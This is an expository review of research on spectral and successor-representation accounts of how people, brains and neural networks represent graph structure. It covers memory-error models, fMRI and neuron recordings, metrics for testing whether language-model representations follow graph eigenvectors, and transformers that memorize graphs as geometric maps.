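Their explanation is that people sometimes misremember the order of events. When a new picture appears, the learner should record a transition from the picture just before it. Suppose the learner instead recalls the picture t steps further back with probability (1 − η)ηᵗ, where η lies between 0 and 1 and t = 0 is correct recall. The recalled picture is then t + 1 steps before the new one, so over a long walk the learned transition matrix approaches

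(1 − η)(P + ηP² + η²P³ + …) = (1 − η)P(I − ηP)⁻¹

Replacing P with its eigenvalue μ, as for the successor representation, gives the spectral filter

(1 − η)μ / (1 − ημ)

The filter is 1 for the constant eigenvector, so the learned probabilities still add up to one. The filter falls steadily as μ decreases. Lynn and colleagues fitted the model to 358 walks. In 40 of them, people seemed to have learned the true probabilities, and in 73 they seemed to have learned nothing. The average fit for the other 245 corresponds to η = 0.74.

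On the graph with three communities, the slowest non-constant eigenvectors of P are a pair with μ = 0.89, whose values vary little within a community. The other eigenvalues lie between 0.16 and −0.55. With η = 0.74, the filter shrinks 0.89 only to 0.68, but it shrinks 0.16 to 0.05 and −0.55 to −0.10. The table shows how much each group of eigenvectors contributes to two transition probabilities, one from a border picture to an interior picture in its own community and one across the border. Small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

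| Eigenvectors | Within, true | Within, learned | Across, true | Across, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Slow pair | 0.108 | 0.082 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| All others | 0.076 | 0.014 | 0.181 | 0.038 |
| Total | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.250 | 0.106 |

The true probabilities are equal only because the faster eigenvectors make up for what the slow pair doesn't contribute at the border. Memory errors suppress the faster eigenvectors, so a step across the border becomes less expected. The learned probability averages 0.170 over the links inside a community, 1.6 times the value across the border.

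This matrix is almost the successor representation. With discount factor η, the successor matrix is M = (I − ηP)⁻¹, so the learned matrix is (1 − η)PM, which differs from M by one extra step and a constant factor. It also equals ((1 − η)/η)(M − I). The two theories therefore predict the same expectations between different pictures, up to a constant factor, and reaction times to those steps cannot distinguish misremembering the past from predicting several steps ahead.

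Lynn and colleagues tested for the memory errors directly by asking people whether each letter in a sequence matched the one shown one, two or three steps earlier. When people reported a match, the letter had often appeared slightly before or after the right position, and the frequency of these errors fell roughly exponentially with their size. The combined estimate of η was 0.73, very close to the value from reaction times. Across individuals, however, the two estimates correlated at only 0.28 (p = 0.047), which is weak evidence that the same errors cause both effects. *Humans parsimoniously represent auditory sequences by pruning and completing the underlying network* reports a similar bias for sequences of sounds and discusses a slightly modified form of Hebbian learning as another possible mechanism.

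Lynn and colleagues also tested jumps between nodes that the graph does not link. They used a ring of 15 nodes, each linked to the two nearest nodes on either side, and inserted 50 of these jumps into each walk. The 78 participants had never seen any of the jumps before, but they responded 28 milliseconds more slowly to jumps of three or four links than to jumps of two. This shows that people learn something about distance beyond the pairs they have seen, though not that they represent positions on the ring with a cosine and a sine.

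### Distances between objects in the brain

Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017), in *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, looked for such distances with fMRI. On the first day, 23 people saw sequences of objects that followed walks on a graph of 12 objects. On the second day, they saw seven of the objects in random order in the scanner. The method relies on adaptation, in which a brain region responds less to an object if it has just responded to one that it represents similarly. In the entorhinal cortex, the response to an object grew with the number of links in the graph between it and the object shown before it. No participant reported noticing any structure.

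Garvert and colleagues then treated the average response to each pair of objects as a distance and used multidimensional scaling to draw a map. Distances on the map correlated with the number of links between objects (r = 0.65, p = 0.003). This is the closest the study comes to a spectral embedding, but it did not compare the map's axes with eigenvectors.

Activity followed communicability as well as the number of links. Communicability is an entry of the exponential of the adjacency matrix A, and it counts all the paths between two objects but gives long paths little weight. A successor matrix gave similar results, although Garvert and colleagues calculated it from A instead of P. A and P have different eigenvectors here because the objects had unequal numbers of neighbours. In a separate group of 26 people, response times followed communicability (p = 0.01) but not the number of links (p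 = 0.69). The response times therefore favour a sum over many paths, but they don't show which matrix or filter produces it.

Recording single neurons gives a more direct measurement. Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues (2024), in *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience*, recorded from 17 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. For each patient, they chose six pictures of people that some neurons responded to selectively. The graph was a triangle with three pictures at the corners and three at the midpoints of the sides. The patients saw the pictures in random order, then in the order of walks on the graph for six rounds, then in random order again.

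Some neurons that had preferred one picture also began to respond to its neighbours (16% of the recorded neurons in the hippocampus and 20% in the entorhinal cortex). Tacikowski and colleagues compared the distances between the neurons' responses with three templates: the number of links, the straight-line distance on the triangle, and a successor template in which the inner pictures lie closer together. The successor template fitted best during the walks. When the order was random again, it still fitted better than the number of links, but no longer significantly better than straight-line distance (p = 0.08).

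The two slowest non-constant eigenvectors of P both have μ = 0.25, and plotting one against the other reproduces this triangle exactly, with the inner pictures at the midpoints. A spectral embedding based on P therefore predicts the triangle's straight-line distances. The same plot for the Laplacian L puts the inner pictures closer to the centre, so that two inner pictures are only 59% as far apart as an outer picture and its neighbour. The neurons' preference for the successor template is evidence against a two-dimensional embedding based on P, but could fit one based on L. With only six pictures and a choice of matrix, the data are not enough to determine whether the neurons follow eigenvectors.

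Studies from 2025 leave the same question open. In *Replay in the human visual cortex during brief task pauses*, 39 people responded to walks on graphs of six images, and their behaviour depended on transition probabilities over several steps, as a successor representation predicts. In *Network structure influences the strength of learned neural representations*, Kahn, Szymula and colleagues (2025) used fMRI and found that the graph affects how faithfully the brain represents the items and how many dimensions the representation occupies. The number of dimensions relates more closely to the spectral theory than distance does, because it depends on the filter, but many different sets of axes can have the same number of dimensions.

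### Structure stored apart from the objects

A successor matrix describes particular objects. If new pictures replace the old ones, the learner has to start again, even if the graph is the same. Whittington and colleagues' *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (2020) objects that theories of this kind cannot explain how quickly people and animals generalize. It proposes a neural network that stores structure and objects separately:

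1. A structural code keeps track of position on the graph. Each move updates it in the same way, whatever object is there.
2. A fast memory binds the current position to the current object.
3. To predict what comes next, the network updates the position and retrieves the object bound to the new one.

After training on many graphs of one kind, the network can learn a new graph of that kind mainly by assigning objects to its positions. In the proposed mapping to the brain, the entorhinal cortex holds the structural code and the hippocampus holds the combinations of position and object.

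In *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models*, Mark, Moran and colleagues (2020) tested whether people apply a structure they have learned to new pictures. On the first day, one group of 30 people learned two hexagonal grids and another 30 learned two graphs with communities. On the second day, both groups learned a hexagonal grid of 36 new pictures from isolated pairs, with some of the links left out. The researchers then asked participants which of two pictures was closer to a target. On the critical questions, the two pictures were equally far from the target by the links shown, but one was closer if a missing link was counted.

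The group that had already learned hexagonal grids answered 54% of these questions correctly, while the other group was at chance, 50%. The difference was small and came from a minority of participants, some of whom were very reliable. Keeping only the seven most informative eigenvectors of a successor matrix can also fill in missing links. This smoothing cannot explain why the first day mattered, because it depends only on the second day's graph, which was the same for both groups.

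A second experiment, with 20 people in each group, used graphs with communities on the second day. Participants who had already learned such graphs reached their targets in fewer steps and more often chose the pictures that connect one community to another, even when this took them away from the target. Mark and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may have transferred a strategy instead of a map.

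These results support separate storage but do not rule out eigenvectors. In Mark and colleagues' model, the stored structure for a hexagonal grid is a set of the grid's eigenvectors, which the learner stretches to fit the size of a new grid and then attaches to the new pictures. They say further experiments are needed to test whether people use such a set. The disagreement with a purely predictive theory is therefore about whether the coordinates come from the current objects' transitions or from a store built up from earlier graphs.

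Brain imaging supports the idea that people represent structure in some reusable form. Baram, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Entorhinal and ventromedial prefrontal cortices abstract and generalize the structure*, found that activity in the entorhinal cortex generalizes across reward-learning problems with the same structure but different stimuli. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* reports that a representation of a graph, independent of the pictures used, appeared in the prefrontal cortex between two scans several days apart.

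Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, extended the test to graphs of different sizes. After four days of training, 28 people saw short sequences of pictures from two hexagonal grids (36 and 42 pictures) and two graphs with communities (35 and 42 pictures). The researchers found the principal components of fMRI activity for one graph and measured how much of the variation in activity for another graph they explained. In the right entorhinal cortex, components from one hexagonal grid explained activity on the other hexagonal grid better than components from the community graphs did. There was no clear effect for communities, although 26 of the 28 participants could say that some pictures came in groups.

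### What a test of eigenvectors would need

The principal components in the 2026 study differ from the ones in the spectral theory. A table of brain activity has a row for each picture and a column for each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue. Its singular value decomposition gives pairs of patterns, one over the voxels and one over the pictures. Mark and colleagues compared the patterns over voxels, which let them compare graphs of different sizes. The Laplacian's eigenvectors are predictions about the patterns over pictures. Two hexagonal grids could share the same patterns over voxels whether or not their patterns over pictures were smooth.

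None of the studies described here compares patterns over pictures with individual eigenvectors, so none is decisive. Such a comparison would need enough pictures to distinguish slow eigenvectors from ordinary distances. It would also have to treat eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues as a group, as with the slow pair on the community graph.

Testing whether people use a stored structure or eigenvectors of the current graph requires a different experiment, in which the two predict different arrangements. Suppose people who know several rings learn a new one with one very weak link. Eigenvectors computed from the new transitions open the ring into an arc, whereas a stored ring stays closed unless the learner switches to another structure. Similarly, suppose a picture in a grid has appeared with only one of its neighbours. The Laplacian's slow eigenvectors place it beside that neighbour and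 slightly further from the centre, whereas a learner who knows that the graph is a grid can place it in the vacant position, close to pictures it has never appeared with.

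## Measuring whether a representation follows a graph

Comparing a representation with individual eigenvectors is easier in a language model than in a brain, because researchers can read every number in every vector. They average the model's vectors for each word, stack the averages in a matrix H with one row per node, and score how well H fits the graph. The result depends heavily on which score they use, and the most common ones measure only whether linked words lie close together.

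### Dirichlet energy and its repairs

The raw Dirichlet energy of H (the sum of squared distances between linked nodes) is zero when every node has the same vector, even though such a representation contains no information about the graph. Halving every vector also divides the energy by four without changing the representation's shape. *Preserving Geometric Integrity in Graph Prompting via Measure-Constrained Optimal Transport* (2026) therefore treats energy values as comparable only within a fixed evaluation procedure.

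Park and colleagues checked their results by recomputing the energy after subtracting the mean from the vectors and dividing by the standard deviation. A collapsed representation then has infinite energy instead of zero. The curves resembled those for the raw vectors but were noisier, especially for rings, because standardizing can amplify noise.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) divides the energy by the sum of squared distances between all pairs of nodes. This removes the effect of scale, but the score for unrelated vectors then equals the fraction of pairs that are linked, which is 0.13 for a ring of 16 nodes and 0.20 for a 4×4 grid. A lower score on the ring than on the grid may therefore reflect only the ring's smaller number of links.

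Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, weight the nodes by degree:

score = Σ (over edges) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σᵢ dᵢ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²

Here hᵢ is row i of H and h̄ is the degree-weighted mean of the rows. Unrelated vectors score about 1.07 on both the ring and the grid. The score is the average of the eigenvalues λ of I − P, each weighted by the share of the degree-weighted variance along its eigenvector.

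### Sixteen words on a ring

For a ring of 16 nodes, the eigenvalues are 1 − cos(22.5° × k). The nonzero ones range from 0.076 for the slowest-varying pair of eigenvectors to 2 for the alternating eigenvector. A perfect circle has all its variance in the slowest-varying pair, so it scores 0.076. Unrelated random vectors spread their variance evenly over the 15 non-constant eigenvectors. Since the eigenvalues add up to 16, these vectors score 16/15, or about 1.07.

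Kowalyshyn and colleagues gave a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, prompts generated from such a ring. The first two principal components showed part of a ring after 200 tokens and a clear ring after 1,400. A forming ring should lower the score, but the score rose from 0.785 for short prompts to 0.828 ± 0.076 for long ones, a change smaller than the spread. (A perfect circle's score also happens to be 0.076.) Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the geometry changes together with the model's predictions, but only the plot of the principal components supports this.

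A PCA plot can show a clear ring even when the score is poor. Suppose the vectors are a mixture of a perfect circle and unstructured noise. A score of 0.828 then means that the circle contributes 24% of the variance. Noise brings the slowest pair's total to 34%, or 17% per axis, while each of the other 13 directions has only 5%. PCA picks out the two strongest directions, so the plot shows the ring but omits two-thirds of the variance. The pair's true share could differ if the rest is not noise, but with this score it cannot exceed 61%.

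### Which scores can tell eigenvectors apart?

A weighted average of eigenvalues does not show which eigenvectors contribute to it, but reporting each contribution separately does. If H is centred and v is a unit eigenvector, v's share of the variance is ‖vᵀH‖²/‖H‖². Noroozizadeh and colleagues plot these projections for every eigenvector. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, instead split the energy by eigenvector. They find that the overall energy falls from layer to layer while the energy in the slowest directions rises, an increase that the total alone would not show.

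Other scores compare distances. Lepori and colleagues correlate the straight-line distance between two words' vectors with the number of steps between the words on the grid or line. The table shows three scores for six arrangements of the ring of 16, assuming the random vectors have many dimensions.

| Arrangement | Degree-weighted energy | Variance in the slowest pair | Correlation of distances |
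|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect circle | 0.08 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Circle traced twice, so that opposite nodes coincide | 0.29 | 0% | −0.28 |
| Two tight clusters, one for each half of the ring | 0.25 | 82% | 0.54 |
| Alternating between two points | 2.00 | 0% | −0.13 |
| Unrelated random vectors | 1.07 | 13% | 0 |
| Random vectors, each mixed equally with its neighbours' average | 0.40 | 37% | 0.68 |

The circle traced twice and the two clusters have nearly the same energy, although the circle is an exact pair of eigenvectors and the clusters have no internal order. The alternating arrangement is also an exact eigenvector, but it scores worse than random on both energy and correlation. This matters in practice because Noroozizadeh and colleagues find such zigzag directions in some transformers. The share of variance separates most of these cases, but it is still 82% for the two clusters. All of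 that 82% lies along one direction in the plane, whereas a circle has equal shares along both.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the distances in a network with those a theory predicts, usually by rank. Ranks discard the sizes of the distances, so rank-based RSA cannot measure a spectral filter. In the linear network trained on the days of the week, the circle's share of the variance fell from 87% to 49% during training. RSA against a ring would give a perfect score of 1 at both times, because days further apart in the week were further apart in the network.

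Persistent homology, the hole-counting method that revealed the torus in grid-cell activity, can distinguish a closed loop from an open arc. However, it does not use labels, so it also detects a loop when the months are in random order or go around the circle twice.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) train a linear map into two dimensions (four for a torus) to place linked nodes close together. They then measure the probability that a linked pair is closer than an unlinked pair, which is about 0.5 for random vectors. This measure can detect a graph that accounts for very little of the variance, but like the energy, it tests only whether linked nodes are near each other.

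### Tied eigenvalues

Even the share of variance along a single eigenvector is meaningless if another eigenvector has the same eigenvalue, because the two axes can be rotated within their plane. Park and colleagues report cosines of 0.94 and 0.93 between the ring's first two principal components and the predicted eigenvectors, but these values depend on which axes the researchers chose in that plane. Yang and colleagues rotated their predicted grid slightly before placing it beside the measured one, which is legitimate for the same reason. The theorem of Karkada and colleagues predicts embeddings only up to rotation within each group of eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue.

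The solution is to compare whole subspaces:

1. Put an orthonormal basis for the predicted subspace in the columns of a matrix U, and one for the measured subspace in the columns of V.
2. Calculate the singular values of UᵀV. These are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces.
3. Average the squared cosines. The result is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

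*Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) notes that the angles do not depend on which bases we choose. Matsutani and colleagues use the same average to compare a network's subspaces with one another. Kowalyshyn and colleagues suggest measuring the angles to the Laplacian's eigenvectors as a next step.

A random k-dimensional subspace has an average overlap of k/(n − 1) with the prediction. For a plane, this is 13% with 16 nodes but 33% with the seven days of the week, so small sets of concepts need a much higher overlap to be convincing. We also need the subspace's share of the variance, which the overlap doesn't measure. In the mixture of a circle and noise, the planes coincide almost perfectly although the circle's plane has only 34% of the variance.

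The chosen subspace must include either all or none of the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue. For a 4×4 grid, we can test the first two, three or five non-constant eigenvectors, but not the first one or four. Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues should also stay together, because noise can mix them. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) gives a version of the theorem that needs an eigenvalue gap only in the noise-free matrix. So if a theory specifies the graph and the filter, we can work out before measuring anything which groups of eigenvectors should be stable.

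### Controls

A good score is evidence for the theory only if simpler explanations would score worse.

**Shuffled labels.** The researcher keeps the vectors, reassigns the words to them at random, and recalculates the score. If r of R shuffles score at least as well as the true labels, the p-value is (r + 1)/(R + 1). *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) uses this formula for some of its tests.

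A network's architecture and inputs can produce a significant match without any learning, so a shuffle test is not enough. When the same paper compared the similarities between words in different image networks, the true labels gave a closer match than any of the 1,000 shuffles, even in comparisons that included an untrained network.

**Neighbour mixing.** According to *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, mixing each node's random vector once with its graph neighbours' vectors recreates the graph in a PCA plot. In the table above, equal mixing lowers the energy from 1.07 to 0.40. Adding a quarter of the neighbours' average to each vector gives 0.84, about the value Kowalyshyn and colleagues measured.

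**Rival graphs.** A rival should have the same number of links as the true graph, and preferably the same degrees. Suppose we cut a ring of 16 in half and close each half into a ring of eight, which keeps 14 of the 16 original links. A perfect circle scores 0.08 on the true graph and 0.31 on the rival, but two tight clusters, one for each half, score 0.25 on the true graph and 0 on the rival. Comparing the scores lets us detect clusters that we would mistake for a ring if we measured the energy only on the true graph.

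**Held-out links.** If a network represents the whole graph, linked nodes should lie close together even when the network has never seen that link. In a related test of a model's predictions, Kowalyshyn and colleagues replaced the internal vectors for a prompt from one graph with those for a prompt from another, and measured whether the model then favoured neighbours whose links were missing from the first prompt. It did so at layers 26 and 30, but not at layer 16. However, the replacement vectors came from a 1,400-token prompt, long enough to contain those links. A stricter test would remove the links from all the data. It would need a grid, where other short paths connect the two nodes, because removing one link from a ring leaves a chain whose ends should be far apart.

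The researcher should choose the graph, matrix, layer and number of eigenvectors before looking at the plots. Park and colleagues took the ring's cosines from layer 10, where they had already observed the ring. In a smaller model, they found the ring in the second and third components instead of the first two. Both choices are reasonable for exploration, but a model with 32 layers offers 192 plots to choose from if any two of the first four components are allowed.

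### Ring scores in eight models

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, apply several of these controls. Their prompts state a new order for familiar concepts, such as a week in which Monday follows Wednesday, and say that the normal order no longer applies. For each concept, they take the model's vector just before it answers each of 36 questions and average these vectors. They then subtract the overall mean and measure the distance between concepts as one minus the cosine of their vectors. The RSA score is the rank correlation between these distances and the number of steps round the ring. They always use the layer three-quarters of the way through the model, although other layers score slightly higher.

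The table gives averages over ten random orders.

| Model | Days, new order | Months, new order | Days, usual order | Months, usual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.81 | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-E4B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
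| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The eighth model, Llama-8B, scored 0.08 and did not form the new ring. The usual order is a good rival graph because it is also a ring with the same number of links. In a direct check with Gemma-31B under the new rule, the days scored 0.84 for the new order and −0.04 for the usual one. Without the rule, they scored −0.10 for the new order and 0.87 for the usual one, so the vectors themselves must have moved.

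To test significance, David and Fomin shuffled the labels 2,000 times for each order. In the two largest models, all ten orders passed for each of five sets of concepts, with p ≤ 0.008 for sets of seven and p < 0.001 for sets of twelve. The p-value for seven concepts cannot be much smaller because a ring of seven looks the same after any of 14 rotations and reflections. So 14 of the 5,040 possible orderings match it, and a random shuffle produces one of them 0.3% of the time.

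These tests show convincingly that the concepts follow the stated order, but the score is weaker evidence that the ring is closed. The distances between seven evenly spaced points on a straight line have a rank correlation of 0.62 with the ring's distances. When David and Fomin asked for a line instead of a ring, Qwen-27B still scored 0.65 against the ring, compared with 0.71 when they asked for a ring. They therefore also divide the distance between the first and last concepts by the typical distance between neighbours. In Gemma-31B, this ratio fell from 2.09 to 1.09 when they stated in the prompt that the last day leads back to the first. In Qwen-27B, it fell only from 1.96 to 1.36.

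Persistent homology gave a consistent result for Gemma-31B. The main loop was 11.5 times as persistent as in random points when arbitrary words were arranged in a ring, and 2.0 times as persistent when words were arranged in a tree. David and Fomin treat this only as supporting evidence, because 7 to 12 points are very few for the method.

David and Fomin also compare the RSA scores with other measures across the eight models. The rank correlation is 0.93 with the planarity of the ring (how rarely its outline crosses itself in a PCA plot) and 0.83 with how often the model correctly names the next item in the new order. The first correlation mainly shows that two summaries of the same vectors agree. The second is more interesting because it connects the geometry to behaviour, but larger models tend to do better on both. David and Fomin acknowledge that the correlations are not independent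 of model size, so the results do not show that a clearer ring makes a given model more accurate.

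## Graphs memorized in a transformer's weights

A transformer can memorize a graph by training on its links, with one node of each link as the input and the other as the correct next token. The graph is then stored in the network's weights, much as a language model stores facts from its training text. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch this way and examined the vectors the networks learned for the nodes.

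### Lookup tables and maps

On the usual account, a network stores such facts in an associative memory. Each node u has a vector Φ(u) that is unrelated to the other nodes' vectors, and a separate matrix W records the links. The network's score for v as the node after u is

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = Σ (over links) Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ

If the vectors have length one and are perpendicular, the score is 1 for linked nodes and 0 for all other pairs. W is then the adjacency matrix A in rotated coordinates. On a ring of months, January would have the same score of 0 with March as with July.

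A geometric memory scores a pair of nodes u and v by the dot product of their vectors, Φ(u)·Φ(v), without a separate table. The vectors are arranged so that the score falls as the distance between the nodes in the graph grows. A memory with a separate table can also reproduce the links, but only the geometric one relates nodes that never appeared together in training.

### Finding the first step of a path

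Noroozizadeh and colleagues compared the two accounts with a task that should be very hard for a lookup table. In a path-star graph, many separate paths of equal length start at one root. Given the last node of a path, the network must write out the whole path from the root. Only the first step is difficult, since every later node has a single successor. To find it, a network with a lookup table would have to trace the path backwards one link at a time. It would have to learn the whole chain of lookups at once, because a partly correct chain earns no credit, so the expected training time grows exponentially with path length.

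In Bachmann and Nagarajan's original version of this task, each prompt lists the links of a new graph. Transformers trained on next-token prediction do no better than chance on it, even when the graph is tiny. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead trained each network on all the links of one fixed graph, in both directions, and on 75% of its paths. The graphs had up to 50,000 nodes, and the paths had 6 to 10 steps. On the remaining paths, the networks predicted the first step with up to 100% accuracy, compared with 0.01% for a random guess among 10,000 paths. They succeeded even when the path examples trained only the first step. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also solved the task.

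The network may have solved the task by comparing node vectors. The last node of a path lay closer to the first node of the same path than to the first nodes of other paths, so the network could choose the root's neighbour that best matched the last node. With the node vectors frozen at their random starting values, the same transformer failed even after 50,000 passes through the data.

The graph's Laplacian predicts this arrangement. The eigenvectors with its smallest nonzero eigenvalue are zero at the root and grow steadily in magnitude along each path, and their values at any given distance from the root sum to zero across the paths. A spectral embedding therefore places all the nodes of a path in the same direction from the root, with a different direction for each path. A graph with 10,000 paths has 9,999 of these eigenvectors, more than the networks could have held in their 384 or 784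 dimensions, but any linear projection of the embedding keeps the nodes of a path on a line.

### Four explanations that fall short

Training on paths does not seem necessary for a network to learn a map, though it would be the simplest explanation. The nodes of each path also clustered in networks trained only on single links. Brief further training on the first steps of paths then gave these networks high accuracy on unseen paths, although the accuracy soon collapsed. Link-only training also produced maps of four small graphs, including a ring of 15 nodes and a 4×4 grid.

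The small networks that Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested had enough room for a lookup table, so a lack of room does not explain the maps. With the node vectors frozen and only the layer between input and output trained, these networks memorized every link. Maps also formed without weight decay or dropout, two common methods that discourage memorization.

Gradient descent seems to find a table more easily than a map. With frozen vectors, a wide network learned the table for a small path-star graph in two steps, whereas the map took about 100. The comparison is imperfect because the two-step result used a learning rate of 0.1, which was too high for a map to form, but it still gives no reason to think that the table is harder to find.

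The last candidate explanation is that a map may describe the graph in fewer bits than a table of its links. A table needs about log₂ n bits for each link, and a two-dimensional map of a ring needs about 2 log₂(n/2) bits for each node. For the ring of 15 nodes, the table needs 59 bits and the map needs 87. If the table must store each link in both directions, it needs 117 bits, so the map is shorter. But a transformer also formed maps of the small graphs when it saw each link in only one direction.

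The map does not have the advantage of smaller weights either. Noroozizadeh and colleagues show that, for this ring, a table with links in both directions needs a total squared weight of 30 and a map needs at least 15. A perfect circle needs 61, because its squared radius must be 4.1 for each neighbour to score 1 more than the node two steps away.

These experiments rule out simple versions of the four explanations. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open whether a subtler measure, such as how flat the loss is around each solution, would favour the map.

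Their experiments also suggest that the starting weights affect whether a network learns a map or a table. They trained a network with one middle layer on the ring of 15, using a learning rate of 0.0001. The network learned a map when the node vectors started small (standard deviation 0.02). When they started large (standard deviation 1), they stayed almost perpendicular to one another and the network learned a table. With a higher learning rate or strong weight decay, it learned a map despite the large starting vectors. Linear networks trained on feature tables also need small initial weights to learn the predicted geometry. One reason may be that large random vectors already work well as keys for a lookup table, so training moves them little.

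### A two-layer model that keeps only the slow eigenvectors

To study the map without competition from a table, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the middle layers. Each node in the remaining model has one vector, which serves both as input and as output. The vectors are the rows of a matrix V, and the model's probability for node j after node i is

qᵢⱼ = exp(vᵢ·vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(vᵢ·vₖ)

Training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log qᵢⱼ over the true neighbours. The vectors had 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes and enough to represent every eigenvector. Yet on the ring and the grid, only the two slowest non-constant eigenvectors remained. Earlier analyses of embeddings obtained a similar cutoff by assuming few dimensions, early stopping, explicit regularization or training on multi-step walks, none of which applies here.

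Gradient descent changes the vectors according to

V̇ = ηCV, where C = (P − Q) + (P − Q)ᵀ

Here V̇ is the rate of change of V, η is the learning rate, P is the graph's random-walk matrix and Q is the matrix of the model's probabilities. Training stops when CV = 0, which means that C maps the directions remaining in V to zero. C itself never becomes zero, because that would require the model to give each node exactly zero probability of following itself.

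On a ring, if the initial vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the matrices P, Q and VVᵀ share the ring's eigenvectors throughout training, so we can follow each eigenvector separately. If an eigenvector has eigenvalue μ in P and q in Q, the component of V along it changes at the relative rate 2η(μ − q).

At first, each node's vector has a large dot product only with itself, so the model predicts that every node follows itself. Q is then close to the identity matrix, so q is about 1 and the rate is about −2ηλ. All the non-constant components shrink, and the fastest-varying ones shrink fastest. This makes neighbouring nodes' vectors more alike, so the model shifts probability from each node to its neighbours and q falls. A component stops shrinking when q reaches μ. For the slowest-varying pair of components on a ring of 15 nodes, this happens when the vectors form a circle with a squared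 radius of 6.1.

| Turns round the circle | Eigenvalue of C at the start | Eigenvalue of C at the final circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.66 | −0.06 |
| 3 | −1.38 | −0.29 |
| 7 | −3.96 | −2.01 |

The other components still have negative rates at the final circle, so they continue to fade. The constant component has a rate of zero throughout, but it doesn't affect the probabilities because it adds the same number to every dot product. Longer training therefore makes the circle clearer, unlike in the linear networks trained on feature tables.

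For the ring, no arrangement has a lower loss than the circle. The loss is a convex function of the dot products in VVᵀ, and a matrix of dot products cannot have negative eigenvalues. Under these conditions, any V for which CV = 0 and C has no positive eigenvalue gives the lowest possible loss. The circle meets both requirements, however many dimensions are available. The cutoff on the ring arises because the model uses the same vector for input and output. Making two neighbours' dot product large requires long vectors, which also raise each node's score with itself. Because the circle minimizes the loss, the cutoff doesn't depend on a special preference of gradient descent.

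For graphs in general, Noroozizadeh and colleagues prove the update rule but give only an informal argument for the outcome. They assume that the initial vectors are nearly perpendicular and that all nodes have similar degrees and vector lengths. They also rely on the unproven observation that turning dot products into probabilities barely changes the eigenvectors, and they do not prove that the slow directions reach a rate of zero first. In their experiments, the constant direction had a slightly positive rate, so very long training would eventually make it dominate. The number of eigenvectors that survive on an arbitrary graph remains an open question.

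### Zigzags

Networks with more layers, or with separate input and output vectors, sometimes learn an arrangement in which linked nodes lie far apart and nodes two steps apart lie close together, so a walk along the graph zigzags through the plot. The directions of this arrangement are the eigenvectors of A with negative eigenvalues. On the ring of 15, the most negative eigenvalue is −1.96, which is larger in absolute value than the 1.83 of the slowest-varying pair of eigenvectors.

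A model that uses only slow directions gives each node a high score for following itself, which is wrong if the training data contain no self-links. Zigzags have negative eigenvalues, so including them lowers those scores. As with skip-gram, a model needs separate output vectors to represent zigzags, unless a middle layer supplies the negative sign.

If this is the reason, self-links in the training data should remove the zigzags. Adding a self-link to every node raises all the eigenvalues of A by 1, so the two values become −0.96 and 2.83, which makes the zigzag direction only a third as strong as the slow pair. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues added self-links, the zigzags usually disappeared.

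They suggest that this also explains why statements such as "Paris is Paris" can help a network combine two facts. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) proves that a simplified network fails at two-step inference without such statements and does better with them. A pair of linked nodes shows how the eigenvalues could produce this effect. Without self-links, A has the eigenvalues 1 and −1. If the network weights each eigenvector by the absolute value of its eigenvalue, the two nodes' vectors are perpendicular. With self-links, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the vectors coincide. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in another simplified model, the vectors of linked entities align when training includes identity statements and otherwise stay nearly perpendicular. Neither result establishes that zigzags cause the difficulty in a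 full transformer.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues still count a zigzag as geometric memory, because the vectors follow the graph's eigenvectors and a probe could recover the slow ones. Under this broader definition, linked nodes don't have to lie close together, so a model can have geometric memory without the shape that the slow eigenvectors predict.

### Why transformers learn untidier maps

The two-layer model's vectors closely match the slow eigenvectors, but a transformer's vectors only resemble them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that a transformer's memory is a mixture of a map and a lookup table. They have no method for separating the two in a network with many layers, so the conjecture is untested. Part of the difference would exist even without a lookup table, because the two-layer model cannot represent negative eigenvalues and a transformer's extra layers remove that restriction.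 The restriction makes a perfect circle the best solution for the two-layer model.

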